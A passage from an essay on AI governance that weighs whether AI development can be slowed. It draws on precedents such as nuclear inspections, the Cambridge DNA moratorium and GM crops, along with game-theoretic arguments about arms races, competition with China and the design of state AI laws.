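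Signs of this change would include more classified contracts, large training runs outside the United States, and senior researchers leaving companies that publish safety tests for those that don't. A new data centre abroad is weak evidence on its own, because cheap energy and foreign investors already attract companies.

### Rules and audits that restore consent

Cambridge is the best example of rules that restored enough consent for an activity to continue. Its council halted the work until someone judged it safe. In AI, Illinois's audits and the White House accord address part of the problem, but no public body has imposed a similar halt.

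Better safety does not reliably increase public support, either. American nuclear plants became much more dependable after the utilities set up INPO to inspect them. Yet in 2016, after 37 years of inspections, only 44% of Americans favoured nuclear power. Support recovered later, as people became more concerned about energy supply. The inspections may still have prevented an accident that would have ended the industry.

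INPO also worked partly because reactor owners had to share the cost of a rival's accident. Similar cost-sharing would be hard to arrange for AI. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Governments could require developers to pay into a common fund, with the state covering losses above the fund's limit. Each company would then have a financial reason to object when another was careless.

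The public would also need information written for it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus covering them. This is sensible if someone independent checks the document. The best early sign would be an auditor's finding that delayed a release, because it would show that the audit could have consequences for a company.

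On present evidence, the most likely outcome is a combination of slightly slower construction, more internal use and fairly weak audits. A company might accept audits of its public products partly to keep officials away from its internal ones.

### Can people leave a valuable technology undeveloped?

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people often slow valuable technologies out of caution, such as nuclear energy, GM food, recombinant DNA, human cloning and much medical research. She was replying to the many people in AI safety who once dismissed slowing AI as hopeless. Caution can also be deadly. Grace reports that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

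Three of those examples are less encouraging than they look. American utilities stopped ordering reactors mostly for financial reasons, the DNA moratorium in Cambridge lasted about seven months, and farmers planted GM crops across the Americas while Europe refused them. These cases show that a profitable technology can spread much more slowly than it might, but not that the world can give one up for long. Human cloning is a better example because many countries have avoided it without a treaty that binds them all, although nobody was earning billions from it when they chose to do so.

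Grace also disputes the idea that AI must be an arms race. In a simple arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Grace adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. With a 50% chance of disaster, one player's expected payoffs are:

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
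|---|---|---|
| **This player builds** | −1 | −6 |
| **This player holds back** | 0 | −10 |

Each player's best choice is now to do what the other does. With these numbers, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. In between, both players can be content to hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

Grace admits that the payoffs are invented, and changing them can greatly alter the results. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds about 8%. But the 90% figure does not change, because if a rival builds, a player faces the same risk of extinction whether or not it builds too. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes an agreement easier to keep without giving anyone much reason to stop alone. Anthropic's position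 fits this model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, looks at a wider set of technologies. States considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas argues that people tend to forget weapons that nobody built, and so underestimate how often restraint happens. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, though many need further investigation.

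Some of these cases were probably not restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol ones, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are also a limited comparison for AI, because nine countries have nuclear weapons even though others gave up their programmes. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, restraint by most developers would not be enough to prevent one.

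Maas acknowledges that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022, all three conditions seemed weak or absent for AI. Public aversion has since grown, and 52% of Americans are now more concerned than excited about AI. But the commercial obstacle to restraint has grown too, because each new AI model earns money that helps pay for the next, whereas a nuclear-powered aircraft could earn nothing until it flew.

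### China and commercial demand

The usual argument against slowing AI is that someone worse will build advanced AI first. Grace recounts a version from the writer Scott Alexander, who worried that safety campaigners would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies. Politicians make the point more bluntly, as when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the "AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

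Older cases support this argument mainly where a government sees a military advantage. The Navy kept its reactors, and the Pentagon replaced each supplier that refused it. By contrast, Germany closed its nuclear plants while France kept running its own, and Europe refused GM crops that Americans were growing profitably. Falling behind cost Germans and other Europeans money but did not make them fear for their security.

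Competition with China is therefore a strong obstacle to a one-sided halt on frontier models, but a poor reason to oppose parental controls or noise limits. How much it matters also depends on the length of the delay. Blocking a tenth of new data centre capacity might delay AI development by about five weeks, which would give China the lead only if its developers were less than five weeks behind.

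China would not necessarily ignore the danger. Grace points out that its courts imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes, even though such research might have given the country an advantage. If each government refuses to slow down only because it fears the other won't, either could propose a mutual slowdown. They would still need to check compliance, which would probably be easier to do by counting chips than by inspecting code.

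Commercial demand may be the harder obstacle. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought that regulation to slow AI would fail because voters and politicians like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Voters have since rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so he seems to have overestimated their enthusiasm. But he may still be right that regulation to slow AI will fail. The states have not required developers to slow down, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars that it can pay for only by growing.

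### Reforming institutions instead of freezing them

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from change. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. Their position builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

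Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years. They would ask how to make trials faster and still safe, whereas an enthusiast might ignore the delay and a defender of the status quo might be content with it. They accept that slowing change can give people more time, but object when resistance or restrictions keep out something better, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also want more spending on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI when prevention fails.

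The German phase-out supports the warning about the harm of simply blocking a technology. Detroit's rule that police need more than a facial recognition match to make an arrest supports the case for reform, because it fixed a procedure and let officers keep the software. Cambridge did something similar for DNA research. In all three places, the quality of the institutions mattered at least as much as the technology.

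Kapoor and colleagues' approach is less reassuring about dangers inside a developer's own computers. A hospital's caution can slow the spread of a medical AI, but not a developer's use of one model to write the next model's code. They take self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. They report that expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by frontier agents, which suggests that AI could not yet do open-ended research unaided. If that changes quickly, society will have less time to adapt than they expect. Resilience would still help, because a hospital's stronger defences work against an attack whichever company's model is used.

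### Whether careful and large companies gain

A backlash would improve safety most directly if it hurt careless developers more than careful ones, but there is little sign of this. Claude gained a few million users around the time of the ChatGPT boycott, but Anthropic also lost government work because of its limits on military use. The company lists its own safety views as a risk to investors. Opponents of a data centre rarely know whose models will run there, and the noise doesn't depend on which developer rents the servers.

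Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that protesting against "AI" as a single thing can reinforce corporate hype and power, because the word covers too many different systems to have a clear meaning. The argument is persuasive for a campaign that has no specific demand. General hostility to AI applies equally to a hospital's scan reader and a model that can hack a bank, so it gives neither developer a reason to change.

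Shared blame can sometimes push an industry to improve safety, however, as it did when American nuclear utilities set up INPO. AI companies also have reason to worry about each other's accidents, but they can gain customers when a rival fails. Comparable, published safety results would help customers and officials reward the more careful companies. INPO kept its grades confidential, so it is not a model for publishing them.

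Costly rules can favour large companies whether or not those companies are careful, as the approval rules for GM crops favoured Monsanto. Data centre rules may do the same if only the richest developers can pay for their own power stations.

State AI laws avoid much of this problem by applying their full requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and about 0.03% for Anthropic at its early-2026 sales rate. The largest developers would therefore have a small advantage over a mid-sized rival. A start-up below the threshold would pay nothing, which protects competition but could leave a dangerous model outside the rules if a small company learned to build one cheaply.
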